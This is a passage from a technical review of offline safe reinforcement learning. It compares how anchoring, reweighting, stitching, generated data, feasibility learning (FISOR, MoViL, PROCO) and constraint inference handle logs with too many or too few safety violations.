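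The labels depend on the limit as well as the log. If the developer raises the limit to 4, the best policy earns 8.8, and the log with equal shares changes from tempting to conservative. A log from a robot that often crashes and seldom delivers anything is neither tempting nor conservative, because it has a higher cost and a lower reward than the best policy.

### How staying close to the log carries over its average

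Most offline methods limit how far the learned policy can depart from the logged behavior, because their estimates are unreliable far from it. Hong, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) call this anchoring in *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting*. If most of the log is poor, anchoring keeps the policy near poor behavior, even when the log also contains excellent trajectories.

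Under a cost limit, the anchor competes with the price on cost. Suppose a learner maximizes reward minus a price $\lambda$ on cost, minus a weight $w$ times the policy's distance from the log. If it measures distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, then for the log with 10% slow runs the solution is

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{fast})}{\Pr(\text{slow})} = 9\,\exp\!\left(\frac{6-5\lambda}{w}\right).$$

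The 9 is the ratio in the log, and $6-5\lambda$ is the fast route's extra reward minus the penalty for its cost. Meeting the cost limit of 2 requires lowering the ratio to 2/3. When $w = 1$, setting $\lambda = 1.72$ is enough. When $w = 10$, the same $\lambda$ leaves the robot on the fast route 87% of the time, at an average cost of 4.4, and $\lambda$ has to rise to 6.4 to meet the limit.

So the policy can still meet the limit with the anchor in place. A learner with accurate cost estimates would keep raising the penalty on cost until the policy met the limit. But if its estimates are too low, it stops raising the penalty too early, and if the developer weakens the anchor to compensate, the policy may choose actions that the log hardly covers.

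*Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On (2020)* describes a test of conservative Q-learning in a small grid world, with a log that mixed policies of different quality. The method applies a penalty that lowers its value estimates for actions that are rare in the log. At one penalty strength, it found the best route, which took 13 steps. With a penalty ten or a hundred times stronger, it took 17 steps, the same as behavior cloning. With a penalty ten times weaker, it failed to learn the task. The experiment didn't involve safety, but a developer tuning a safe policy also has to choose how strongly to keep it close to the log, and can't test settings as freely.

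*COptiDICE* (Lee, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) generated 10,000 small random problems with a limit of 0.1 on the average cost per step, and collected data with a policy whose cost was either 0.09 or 0.11. With data from the 0.09 policy, methods that stayed near the logged behavior improved on its reward and kept to the limit better than a method that was not held near it. With data from the 0.11 policy, every comparison method violated the limit severely. The two policies' costs differ by only 0.02, so their logs probably cover much the same behavior, and staying near the log is the more likely cause of the failures.

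The full version of COptiDICE generally met the limit even with the second collector. It applies the limit to a deliberately high estimate of cost, which it gets by reweighting the logged records to make the policy's cost as high as possible without moving too far from the original log. Using this high estimate reduced its reward when the log was small.

Yao and colleagues give a bound on how much a mismatch between the log and the best policy can matter. For episodes of $T$ steps, it becomes

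$$|J_c(\pi)-J_c(\pi^*)| \le 2T c_{\max}\Bigl(D_{\mathrm{TV}}(d^{\mathcal D}, d^{*}) + \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^*}\bigl[D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi^*(\cdot\mid s))\bigr]\Bigr).$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the best policy within the limit, $d^{\mathcal D}$ and $d^*$ are the state frequencies of the log and of $\pi^*$, and $c_{\max}$ is the largest cost of one step. The total variation distance $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. The first term measures how much the situations in the log differ from those $\pi^*$ encounters, and the second measures how much the learned policy's choices differ from those of $\pi^*$. The robot has only one situation, so the first term is zero. A policy cloned from the log with 10% slow runs takes the fast route 90% of the time, while $\pi^*$ takes it 40% of the time, so the second term is 0.5 and the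 bound is $2 \times 5 \times 0.5 = 5$. The actual difference in cost is 2.5.

The proof depends on how often the learned policy visits each state, but Yao and colleagues use the state frequencies from the log instead. They argue that a learned policy's frequencies generally lie between those of the log and those of the best policy. This assumption fails when a policy's errors lead it into states that appear in neither the log nor the best policy's behavior, and in safety problems those states may be the most dangerous.

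### Changing the shares by reweighting

A developer can change the proportions of safe and unsafe behavior without collecting new data, by sampling some trajectories more often during training. Hong and colleagues show that this is equivalent to training on a log from a different behavior mix. They scale the total rewards $G_i$ to lie between 0 and 1 and give trajectory $i$ a weight proportional to $\exp(G_i/\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 0.2$, a trajectory with the highest reward counts 148 times as much as one with the lowest. If 5% of trajectories have the highest reward and the rest have the lowest, the highest-reward trajectories make up 89% of the reweighted log.

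They tested this on four simulated robots, using logs that combined 1% to 50% good trajectories with random behavior. With the weights, four standard methods needed only 5% to 10% good trajectories to match their performance on purely expert data. Keeping only the top 10% of trajectories was less effective. When 1% of a log is good, 90% of the trajectories kept this way are still random. On 30 ordinary benchmark logs, which contain more good trajectories, the weights improved plain cloning a lot but made little difference to the other methods.

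These experiments measured only reward. On a tempting log, the same weights would make the policy less safe. In the robot's log with 10% slow runs, the weights would raise the fast route's share from 90% to 99.9% and the clone's cost from 4.5 to about 5.

Yao and colleagues therefore used weights that depend on both reward and cost. (The published formula gives more weight to trajectories farther from the limit, which is probably a misprint.) Reweighting worked when the log covered the full range of outcomes, but failed on a tempting log that lacked the necessary trajectories, because reweighting can't add behavior that isn't in the log. A very small share causes nearly the same problem. If a log has 10 safe trajectories among 1,000, raising their share from 1% to 60% makes the learner see the same 10 trajectories 60 times as often, but it adds no evidence about what happens if the policy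 departs from them slightly.

Weighting by total cost can also fail when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose reckless overtaking causes a crash once in 100 trips. The weighting removes the trip that crashed and keeps the other 99, so the clone overtakes as recklessly as before. Hong and colleagues prove their guarantee only for deterministic environments, with a correction for lucky starting positions. In their tests on simple control tasks with random outcomes, the weights still improved reward, but average reward is much less sensitive to rare disasters than a safety target can be.

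### Cloning everything or only the safe part

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) built DSRL, the benchmark behind many of the results on changing cost limits, and describe it in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. It has 38 tasks: 21 from SafetyGymnasium, 8 from BulletSafetyGym and 9 driving tasks from MetaDrive. For each task, they trained policies by trial and error with several algorithms while gradually raising or lowering the cost limit. They then pooled the trajectories and thinned out those with similar rewards and costs, which left more than 75,000. Because of this thinning, the share of each kind of behavior in a DSRL log doesn't reflect how often any policy behaved that way. A log from ordinary operations would usually be far more lopsided.

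The benchmark also has filters that make the logs harder to learn from. One reduces the amount of data, another relabels some high-cost trajectories as having high reward and low cost to imitate lucky outcomes, and a third removes trajectories from a chosen range. For example, the third filter can make a tempting log by removing the highest-reward trajectories from the lower half of the cost range. On the BulletSafetyGym tasks, methods trained on these tempting logs usually had high rewards and high costs. Removing the highest-reward trajectories from the upper half of the cost range instead tended to make the policies safer.

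The simplest comparison in the benchmark is between a policy cloned from the whole log and one cloned only from trajectories within the limit. The table gives averages for SafetyGymnasium. Rewards are on a scale from 0 to 1, costs are multiples of the limit, and each result averages three limits:

| Tasks | Whole log: reward | Whole log: cost | Safe part: reward | Safe part: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
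| 15 representative tasks | 0.34 | 2.30 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| All 21 tasks | 0.46 | 3.03 | 0.34 | 0.75 |

Cloning only the safe trajectories brought the average cost below the limit but reduced the reward by about a fifth to a quarter. The averages overstate the typical cost of cloning a whole log because the cost on one running task was 13.1 times the limit. Without that task, the average falls from 2.30 to 1.53. Even so, the clone of the whole log exceeded the limit on 15 of the 21 tasks, compared with 4 for the clone of the safe trajectories.

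Those four failures show that safe examples don't guarantee a safe clone. On one task, in which a simulated car earns reward by circling within boundaries, the clone of safe trajectories had 3.38 times the allowed cost. Small errors that build up over a long episode could explain this, although the benchmark didn't test for the cause.

Liu and colleagues also trained five more elaborate methods on the whole logs. On the 15 representative tasks, the four that estimate future costs or correct the log's distribution had average costs between 1.54 and 3.15 times the limit. The Constrained Decision Transformer averaged 1.01 times the limit, with a much higher reward of 0.48. On this benchmark, choosing the data improved average safety more than any of the five algorithms did. Choosing the data works only if the log has enough safe trajectories, which the thinned logs do.

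Lee and colleagues directly varied the share of safe trajectories, meaning those within the cost limit. They built the logs from policies saved during training under various cost limits. On a simulated walking robot, they compared logs with 80%, 50% and 20% safe trajectories. As the safe share fell, the rewards and costs of every method rose. COptiDICE with its high cost estimate was less affected than the other methods, but a version that used the ordinary estimate severely violated the limit when most of the trajectories were unsafe.

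This comparison covers a single task, and later tests were less favorable to COptiDICE. In DSRL, it was among the methods that exceeded the limit on average. Yao and colleagues made six tempting logs by leaving few safe trajectories in them, and COptiDICE exceeded the limit on four, with costs about three to four times the limit.

### Stitching

So far, each trajectory has been either good or bad as a whole. Stitching means joining parts of different logged trajectories into behavior that no single trajectory shows. In the earlier two-driver example, driver A merges gently and then tailgates, while driver B merges sharply and then keeps a safe distance. Every logged trip has a cost of 1, so the clone's average cost is still 1 however a developer filters or weights whole trips. A clone that mixes the two drivers' actions makes as many trips with a cost of 2 as with a cost of 0.

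A learner that estimates future costs can find the trip with no cost by working backward:

1. After the merge, keeping a distance costs 0 and tailgating costs 1, so the lowest possible future cost is 0.
2. A gentle merge costs 0 now and at least 0 later, for a total of 0. A sharp merge has a total of 1.
3. The learner merges gently, as driver A did, and then keeps a distance, as driver B did.

The Constrained Decision Transformer uses return-conditioned imitation, which labels driver A's gentle merge with a future cost of 1 because driver A tailgated afterward. Driver B's sharp merge also gets a 1. The labels record what each driver did next rather than what was possible, so they give no reason to prefer the gentle merge.

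If a developer requests a total cost of 1, the model may merge gently or sharply. A gentle merge incurs no cost, so the model then tailgates, which adds the 1 requested. If it merges sharply, it has already incurred that cost, so it keeps its distance afterward. The total is 1 on every trip, as requested. If the developer requests 0, the model has no merge to imitate, because no logged trip had a total cost of 0.

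Random outcomes cause a different failure. Suppose one action always costs 1, and another costs 0 half of the time and 10 the other half. The only logged examples with a cost of 0 come from the second action, so a model that imitates them will choose it every time, at an average cost of 5. Hong and colleagues say that several return-conditioned methods need a deterministic environment, and they include in this group the 2022 work of Brandfonbrener and colleagues on when such learning succeeds.

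Value-based stitching can work in practice. In one test in *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On*, the log came from a random agent moving through a grid with lava, and only 3.1% of its episodes earned any reward. Critic-regularized regression learned from this log to do better than its best episode. The method also imitates logged actions, but weights each one by its estimated value, so it can copy different parts of different episodes. Conservative Q-learning did much better than the log's average but didn't beat its best episode. The results didn't carry over to a simulated running robot, where critic-regularized regression recovered only part of what the log contained. Both tests measured only reward.

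### When joined pieces are unsafe

Stitching assumes that two trajectories meet whenever their recorded states are the same. This can be false if the people who produced the log relied on information it doesn't contain.

Suppose a parked van hides a pedestrian from the car's camera on 10% of approaches to a crossing. Human drivers can see her through the van's windows, so they brake on those approaches and drive on otherwise. All the approaches look the same to the learner, and in the log, driving on saves time and never leads to a collision. The learner therefore always drives on, which endangers the pedestrian on 10% of approaches.

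The usual safeguards don't help. Driving on makes up 90% of the logged actions at the crossing, so always driving on has a coefficient of only about 1.1. A pessimistic learner therefore adds almost no penalty, and more data of the same kind only make its wrong estimate more precise. A clone brakes on 10% of approaches, but at random, so it still drives on 90% of the time when someone is there.

Stitching adds a danger because it can combine one actor's situation with another's response. Suppose drivers with worn tires brake early at a wet bend, while drivers with new tires brake late. If the log doesn't record tire condition, late braking appears safe for everyone at that bend. A learner could then combine the start of a trip on worn tires with late braking that is safe only on new tires.

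Imitating whole trajectories offers some protection in such cases. If a model's input includes the history of the trip, early caution may be a clue that the tires are worn, and the model can keep driving cautiously. Methods that can't stitch therefore avoid some unsafe combinations, but they also miss the useful ones. They don't help when a pedestrian appears and nothing in the history hinted at it. To make the policy safe in that case, the developer has to record the missing information, know from another source when driving on is dangerous, or run a test.

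### Coverage against quality

Stitching can make use of poor trajectories, which may contain good parts or show which actions to avoid. This raises the question of whether a developer should prefer a log of excellent behavior or one that covers more situations and actions. Several studies have compared the two, but most measured only reward.

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, collected logs from expert policies with different amounts of random noise added to their actions. The tasks were moving a four-legged robot through a maze and manipulating a pen with a robotic hand. Policies trained on the logs generally performed better as the noise made the logged states more varied, even though it also made the logged actions worse.

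Another of their experiments suggests why. On six tasks, they compared the learned policy's actions with those of a near-optimal policy, both in logged states and in states the learned policy reached by itself. In many tasks, further training by trial and error improved the policy's actions only in the states it reached by itself. Those states were its main weakness, as it had already learned about as much as it could in the logged ones. Park and colleagues recommend prioritizing data coverage over data quality, particularly around the states a good policy is likely to visit.

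van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang (2025), in *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality*, report a more extreme result. They trained policies to schedule factory jobs on machines, using logs from simple rules, a genetic algorithm or purely random choices. The table shows how much longer the resulting schedules were than the best known ones:

| Source of the log | Best schedules from this source | Policy from value-based learning | Policy from cloning |
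|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 28.2% | 10.7% | 21.9% |
| Genetic algorithm | 6.7% | 13.1% | 13.9% |

The value-based method learned more from random schedules than from good ones, while cloning did better with the good ones. Across eight logs, greater coverage correlated strongly with shorter schedules from the value-based method (rank correlation −0.95), but the quality of the logged schedules had almost no correlation with its results. Results from the genetic algorithm's log varied a good deal between training runs, so the ranking of the two logs is less certain than the contrast between the value-based method and cloning.

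Scheduling is unusually favorable to random data. Every schedule has the same number of steps, so a random policy gets as far as an expert one, and the immediate rewards for each step add up exactly to the final objective. Van Remmerden and colleagues removed these properties one at a time. When episodes could end early at random, the policy trained on random data went from the best of four to the worst. It also became the worst when they replaced the rewards with a crude substitute and, by a negligible margin, when they gave the whole reward at the end.

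Safety problems often lack the same properties. A crash usually ends the episode, so a random driver produces little data about the later parts of a trip. Serious harms are also rare, so they don't provide a steady signal. The result therefore gives little reason to expect a log of random driving to be better than a log of careful driving.

The better choice of logs also depends on how closely the trained policy fits them. In *State Diversity Matters in Offline Behavior Distillation*, Lei, Cheng and Tao (2025) compared varied logs, from policies of random to medium skill, with expert logs, from policies of medium to expert skill. On two of three simulated robots, the expert logs gave better results when the policy fitted the data closely, and the varied logs did when it fitted poorly. A policy that makes few mistakes stays in the states an expert visits and mostly needs good examples there,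 while one that makes many mistakes leaves those states and needs examples of what to do in others.

None of these studies measured a safety cost, but Noguchi and Yamamoto's driving experiment measured collisions. Adding a noisier log to the low-noise one reduced collisions, while adding fully random driving increased them. This fits the view that varied data help most when they are added to competent behavior and stay close to it. Collecting varied data can also be unsafe, because the noise that improves coverage can cause accidents during logging.

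### Do generated data add information?

If a log lacks useful trajectories, a developer can train a model to generate some. OASIS, the method of Yao and colleagues, does this with a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic examples. It works as follows:

1. Train the diffusion model on short sequences of logged states, each labeled with its total reward and cost.
2. Start from a logged state and request a sequence with high reward and a cost that suits the limit.
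3. Use other models, also trained on the log, to fill in the actions, rewards and costs.
4. Train an offline method with a price on cost on the generated data.

When trained on the original data from the six tempting logs, the offline method had costs of about two to five times the limit on every task. With the generated data, it met the limit on all six. For one task, a generated dataset less than 2% the size of the original log was enough to train a good policy. On one drone task, though, the reward was only 0.13, compared with 0.62 for a clone that exceeded the limit.

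The generator makes existing evidence easier to use. It joins good parts of different trajectories and raises their share of the data, so the anchor in the offline method now holds the policy near safe behavior. But it adds no new information about the environment. If two worlds would produce the same log, they would also produce the same generator and the same generated data, so the new data can't help anyone tell the worlds apart. OASIS therefore overcame a limit of a particular algorithm.

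The quality of the generator matters greatly. Yao and colleagues also tried an older kind of generator, which produced trajectories much like the originals, largely regardless of the requested reward and cost. Policies trained on its output exceeded the limit on five of the six tasks. Generation can also lose information. Lei and colleagues condensed large logs into tiny synthetic ones to speed up training, and the resulting policies scored 9 to 65 points lower than policies trained on the full logs, on a scale where 100 is expert performance.

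A generator also relies on assumptions about how logged cases extend to new ones. It may correctly join two sequences that meet, but it can also produce a connection that the real system can't follow. The cost labels don't reliably expose such errors, because they come from a model trained on the same log. Yao and colleagues prove a bound on how far a policy trained on generated data can exceed the limit, but the bound depends on the error between the generator's output and the behavior of the best safe policy. They assume this error is bounded but don't show that it is small. If the log contains no safe way through some situation, more samples from the generator won't supply one. A physics simulator or a generator trained on other data might, because it adds information from outside the log.

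## Logs that contain few or no violations

Careful data collection prevents accidents, so the resulting log may contain no violations. A clone matches the average violation rate of its log, so a clone of this log should be safe, but only if the behavior policies avoided accidents without help. If an operator kept grabbing a robot just before it hit a wall, the log contains the approach to each accident but not the accident itself, and it doesn't show where the danger began.

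### Safe states that already lead to a violation

Suppose a test car drives at 20 m/s toward a barrier, in a lane too narrow for swerving, and can brake at up to 8 m/s². It needs $20^2/(2\times 8) = 25$ meters to stop. At 30 meters from the barrier, it can still stop in time. At 15 meters, it hasn't touched anything, so its logged cost is zero, but even with full braking it will hit the barrier at about 12.6 m/s.

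*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) defines a state as feasible if some policy starting there can satisfy the constraint at every future step, and infeasible if every policy eventually violates it. The car at 15 meters is in a safe but infeasible state because it hasn't violated the constraint yet but can no longer avoid doing so.

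Suppose the operators pull the barrier away at the last moment and end the recording. A car that doesn't brake covers the last 25 meters in 1.25 seconds, so at ten records per second, each such run adds about a dozen records of infeasible states to the log, all with a cost of zero. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* describes the same problem in robotics, where interventions end recordings in states from which inertia would have carried the robot into an obstacle.

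### Why feasibility values need violations

A feasibility value measures the worst violation that lies ahead if the policy does everything possible to avoid one. Let $h(s)$ be negative in a state without a violation and positive in a state with one. Keswani and colleagues use $-1$ and 25. The value of a state is then

$$V_h^*(s) = \min_{\pi}\max_{t\ge 0} h(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s,$$

and the state is feasible if $V_h^*(s) \le 0$. The car has a value of $-1$ at 30 meters and 25 at 15 meters, although $h(s)$ is $-1$ at both.

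To learn these values from a log, an algorithm repeatedly applies the update

$$Q_h(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma\max\{h(s),\, V_h(s')\}, \qquad V_h(s') = \min_{a'} Q_h(s',a'),$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. This carries the warning from a logged crash back to earlier states. A state $k$ steps before an unavoidable crash gets the value $-1 + 26\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that is 24.7 one step before the crash and 22.0 twelve steps before.

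If every logged cost is zero, $h(s) = -1$ in every record. Setting all values to $-1$ satisfies the update, because $(1-\gamma)(-1) + \gamma(-1) = -1$. The car therefore gets the same value at 15 meters as at 30, and more data of the same kind won't change this.

The error can make a learned policy more dangerous than one that imitates the logged behavior. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (2024) introduced FISOR, which learns feasibility values, then reward values, then a policy guided by both. The policy is trained to increase reward in states that appear feasible and to reduce violations in the others. When every state appears feasible, it is trained only to increase reward.

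Replacing the numerical values with yes-or-no labels doesn't help. MoViL, the method in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, starts with the set of all violation-free states and repeatedly removes those from which every action leads out of the remaining set. In a log without violations, every recorded step leads to a state still in the set, so nothing in the log would lead the method to remove a state.

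This works well when the log contains violations. In one test, a simulated car moved at constant speed past a round obstacle, and the log had 200,000 steps with random or extreme steering, many of them starting near the obstacle. MoViL wrongly accepted 0.42% of the states from which a collision was unavoidable and wrongly rejected 0.62% of the feasible ones. FISOR accepted none of the infeasible states but rejected 5.52% of the feasible ones. The paper also proves that MoViL keeps a set of feasible states if the behavior policy was likely enough to choose actions that stay in the set and MoViL estimates those probabilities accurately. Deleting the violations from a log breaks the accuracy condition, because states with no safe continuation then seem to have one.

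### PROCO: supplying the missing rule

PROCO, the method proposed in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation*, makes up for the missing violations with a written description of the safety rule. It works as follows:

1. A language model receives the rule, an explanation of the robot's sensor readings, and an instruction to be a little more cautious than the rule requires. It writes a short program that labels states as safe or unsafe.
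2. The program must flag all of 100 known unsafe samples and between 10% and 30% of the safe log. If it doesn't, the language model gets feedback and tries again, up to ten times.
3. An ensemble of neural networks learns from the safe log to predict the next state.
4. Starting from logged states, these networks simulate one step of the current policy with noise added to its actions. PROCO keeps only the simulated steps that lead to a violation, and counts a step as a violation if any of the five best networks predicts one.
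5. The learner estimates feasibility values from the logged and simulated steps together. It learns reward values and the policy from the original log alone.

In one task, a robot had to stay more than 0.3 meters from hazards and avoid touching pillars. The language model's first program flagged only 2% of the safe log. The second was too strict and flagged 40%. The third used margins of 0.45 meters for hazards and 0.60 meters for pillars, and was accepted.

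One simulated step is useful because these margins are wide. Under the actual rule, the car at 15 meters would need many simulated steps to reach the barrier, and prediction errors would add up along the way. If the program counts a distance of 14 meters at high speed as a violation, a single step is enough to reach one. The feasibility update then propagates this violation back through the logged states.

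The written rule, the explanation of the sensors and the 100 unsafe samples all come from outside the log, while the networks that predict the next state learn only from the log. Two worlds with the same physics but different rules could produce the same safe log, and the description identifies which world the learner is in. It doesn't help if the worlds differ in their physics, for instance in how a car handles on ice that nobody drove on.

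PROCO's developers tested it on 17 simulated tasks, 12 in navigation and 5 in running or swimming under a speed limit. They made safe-only logs by "removing all unsafe data" from benchmark logs with varying amounts of violation. Neither the main text nor the appendix on the tasks explains whether they deleted single records or whole trajectories. They probably deleted single records and kept those leading up to violations, because the paper usually refers to unsafe samples and says that the remaining data had "diverse feasibility levels".

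The table shows the results on these logs. Costs are multiples of 10, so a policy counts as safe if its average cost per episode is at most 10:

| Method | Safe tasks | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 0 of 17 | 0.36 | 4.44 |
| Constrained Decision Transformer | 1 of 17 | 0.57 | 7.84 |
| CAPS | 1 of 17 | 0.38 | 4.96 |
| FISOR | 0 of 17 | 0.50 | 10.70 |
| CAPS with PROCO | 12 of 17 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
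| FISOR with PROCO | 15 of 17 | 0.14 | 0.60 |

FISOR's cost was more than twice that of cloning, as expected of a method that treats every state as feasible. PROCO reduced FISOR's cost on all 17 tasks but also cut the average reward from 0.50 to 0.14. On five tasks the reward was 0.02 or less, so part of the reduction in cost came from robots that accomplished almost nothing. The stated target was zero violations, but the average cost rounded to zero on only two tasks.

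The paper proves that if a method correctly classifies a state as infeasible, adding PROCO cannot make that state look feasible. The theorem is about value estimates, and a policy can behave differently, so it doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that PROCO won't make a policy less safe. On a simulated walking robot, adding PROCO to CAPS raised the safety cost from 0.39 to 2.83 times the threshold. Costs also rose in two of the 17 comparisons with another method, LSPC.

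Removing parts of FISOR with PROCO shows which ones matter:

| Version | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| No simulated steps | 0.19 | 1.27 |
| No instruction to be cautious | 0.17 | 1.51 |
| No checking of the program against data | 0.15 | 1.45 |
| Simulations of five steps instead of one | 0.15 | 4.41 |
| Simulated steps also used for rewards and the policy | 0.05 | 0.58 |

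Most of the harm from five-step simulations occurred in the navigation tasks, where the next state is hard to predict. Longer simulations did little harm in the speed-limit tasks. The result for unchecked programs also shows that the data used for checking matter, and those data include the 100 unsafe samples. A developer with no unsafe examples may therefore get worse results than the main table suggests.

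Another experiment restored some of the deleted unsafe data. With 10% restored, FISOR's average cost fell by about a third, to around 6.9 times the threshold, regardless of which 10% was used. With PROCO, it was about 0.75 times the threshold. PROCO's cost rose moderately as more unsafe data was restored, probably because the policy also imitates logged actions and now had more unsafe ones to imitate. With all the unsafe data restored, PROCO was safer, but FISOR alone earned more reward. It therefore makes sense to use logged violations to estimate feasibility and keep them out of the imitation data.

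PROCO's program can apply a rule only if the sensor readings contain the relevant information, and the current version can't work from camera images.

### The case for staying near safe data

Some researchers argue that a safe log can help a policy learn safe behavior even without a description of the safety rule. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained policies with standard offline methods, using data with no safety labels and deliberately wrong rewards: zero everywhere, random, or the true rewards with their signs reversed. On a simulated hopping robot, the resulting policies often outperformed both the behavior policy and a clone of it, and stayed upright longer. Similar effects appeared with several algorithms on dozens of datasets.

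Their explanation is that a pessimistic learner avoids any course of action that leads out of the log. They prove that it approximately solves a constrained problem with an artificial cost:

$$c_{\mathcal{D}}(s,a) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } d^{\mathcal{D}}(s,a)=0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the log contains only safe states, a policy that stays within those states is safe. Li and colleagues therefore call offline reinforcement learning "intrinsically safe" when the data are safe.

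In the barrier example, the log contains two actions at 30 meters. Braking leads to a stopped car, which is recorded until the end of the episode. Driving on leads to a final record just before the barrier, with no data after it. A pessimistic learner assumes the worst about what happens after that record, so it brakes, even though both actions have a logged cost of zero. A clone drives on at the same rate as in the log. Each action it takes appears in the log, but together they lead to a point where the data ends. Li and colleagues show the same contrast in a grid world where recordings stopped early if the agent touched lava. The clone failed, while the pessimistic learner reached the goal with each of the three wrong rewards.

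This protection depends on several conditions:

- The learner must be pessimistic enough about leaving the log at any later step, and not only about its next action.
- The log must cover a policy that can stay inside it for the whole episode. Li and colleagues assume that it covers an optimal policy.
- To perform well with wrong rewards, the learner also needs what they call positive data bias, which means that the policies able to stay within the log also earn high true rewards.
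- An interrupted recording has to look like missing data. If the log marks the interruption as a normal ending, or shows the car rolling to a stop where the barrier used to be, driving on appears to have a safe continuation. This last condition follows from how pessimism works and isn't one that Li and colleagues state.

The failures on PROCO's safe-only logs don't refute the theorem, because the tests included none of the algorithms that Li and colleagues name as having the survival property. FISOR's feasibility update has no penalty for reaching a state where the log ends, and its network can fill in the missing value from nearby states that all look safe. CCAC, another tested method, uses cautious cost estimates but was safe on only 3 of 17 tasks. The tests show that several current safety methods lack the survival property in practice, but they don't show how a more strongly pessimistic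 learner would have done.

Outside a grid world, the learner also needs a threshold for how close a state must be to the logged states to count as covered by the log. At 20 m/s, a difference of a few meters can determine whether a car can stop in time.

### Whole trajectories and leftover records

Cloning failed on all 17 of PROCO's safe-only logs, whereas cloning the safe trajectories in DSRL kept the average cost within the limit. One likely reason is that a complete safe trajectory contains more information than the same number of separate safe records. In a deterministic environment, it shows at least one safe way to continue from each of its states to the end of the episode. The car at 15 meters could not appear on such a trajectory unless someone intervened, but it could easily appear in a log from which a developer deleted only the moments of impact.

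The cost limits also differ. DSRL's SafetyGymnasium results are averages over limits of 20, 40 and 80, while PROCO's threshold is 10. The average clone in the PROCO tests had a cost of about 44, which would be about 1.3 times the limit on DSRL's scale, compared with 0.75 for the clones of safe trajectories. This comparison is rough because the task sets differ, but it suggests that the stricter threshold explains much of the gap and that leftover records may explain the rest.

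A more direct comparison comes from Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*. They cloned either whole safe trajectories or short safe segments, which could come from trajectories that broke the limit elsewhere. Costs are multiples of the limit:

| Tasks | Whole trajectories: reward | Whole trajectories: cost | Segments: reward | Segments: cost |
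|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 from SafetyGymnasium | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 1.20 |
| 4 from BulletSafetyGym | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.39 | 2.42 |
| 3 driving tasks | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

In the first two groups, clones trained on segments had much higher costs than clones trained on whole trajectories, for about the same reward. On the driving tasks, whole trajectories led to the higher average cost, but one task with a cost of 3.25 accounts for that. The clones trained on segments earned a reward of at most 0.10 on every driving task, so they may have stayed safe by making little progress. The two datasets also differed in size and selection, so the missing continuations may not explain the whole difference.

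Feasibility estimates are still needed when the logs contain complete trajectories. In the MoViL experiments on eight BulletSafetyGym tasks, a policy cloned from high-reward trajectories with a cost of at most 10 had an average cost close to that limit. Checking each of the policy's actions against the learned feasibility estimates, and replacing actions that failed, lowered the average cost to 0.04 times the limit, with some loss of reward.

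### Inferring the rule from demonstrations

If nobody can write the rule down, a learner may be able to infer it from what careful people avoid. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) describes an early method that generates trajectories the demonstrator could physically have followed but didn't, and treats them as unsafe. It then searches for a set of forbidden states consistent with both the demonstrations and these unsafe trajectories.

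Inferring a rule from a demonstrator's compliance depends on knowing what the demonstrator wanted. Suppose a commuter sits in heavy traffic beside an empty bus lane. If the learner is given the commuter's goal of arriving quickly, it can treat staying out of the bus lane as evidence that a rule forbids using it. Without that goal, it can't rule out that the commuter just prefers the slower lane.

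Even when the goals are known, demonstrations of one task leave much of the rule undetermined. The commuter's route never enters the side streets, so a rule that forbids them fits the recordings as well as one that allows them. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, explain why methods often choose the stricter rule. These methods look for a constraint that penalizes the learner's policy as much as possible relative to the expert's. If the learner's policy has some chance of visiting every reachable state, a constraint that forbids every state the expert didn't visit separates the two policies best.

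Recordings of other tasks narrow the set of constraints that could explain the behavior. For example, a delivery driver who follows the same traffic rules enters side streets, which rules out a constraint against entering them. Kim and colleagues therefore look for a single constraint that fits experts with different known rewards. Different goals among the behavior policies make the logs more informative, even if all the policies are equally careful.

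Identifying the constraint exactly would take many different expert policies. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the constraint is a list of $SA$ numbers. Kim and colleagues prove that $SA$ distinct expert policies determine it, apart from its scale, if none of their occupancy measures is a mixture of the others and each expert could earn a higher reward without the constraint. A small problem with 100 states and 5 actions would need 500 such experts. An expert whose highest-reward policy already satisfies the constraint doesn't help to locate the boundary.

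Kim and colleagues consider exact recovery the wrong goal for realistic problems. For a single task, they prove the weaker guarantee that a policy trained under the learned constraint earns at least as much reward as the expert and exceeds the expert's true cost by an error that shrinks with further training. This guarantee doesn't necessarily hold for a new task, where an overly strict constraint may forbid necessary actions. Their method must also solve a new reinforcement learning problem for each candidate constraint, which in practice requires a simulator or live interaction as well as the log.

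They contrast this with a 2023 proposal by Lindner and colleagues that doesn't require known rewards. It allows only mixtures of the demonstrated safe trajectories and treats all other behavior as unsafe. This avoids guessing where the boundary between safe and unsafe behavior lies, but a robot that has only seen people set the table could do very poorly at clearing it.

### What a few labeled bad trajectories add

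Examples of bad behavior help the learner distinguish unsafe behavior from safe behavior. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) combined a small set of trajectories labeled as bad with a large unlabeled log of trajectories that all earned high rewards but varied in safety. Neither set included rewards or costs for individual steps.

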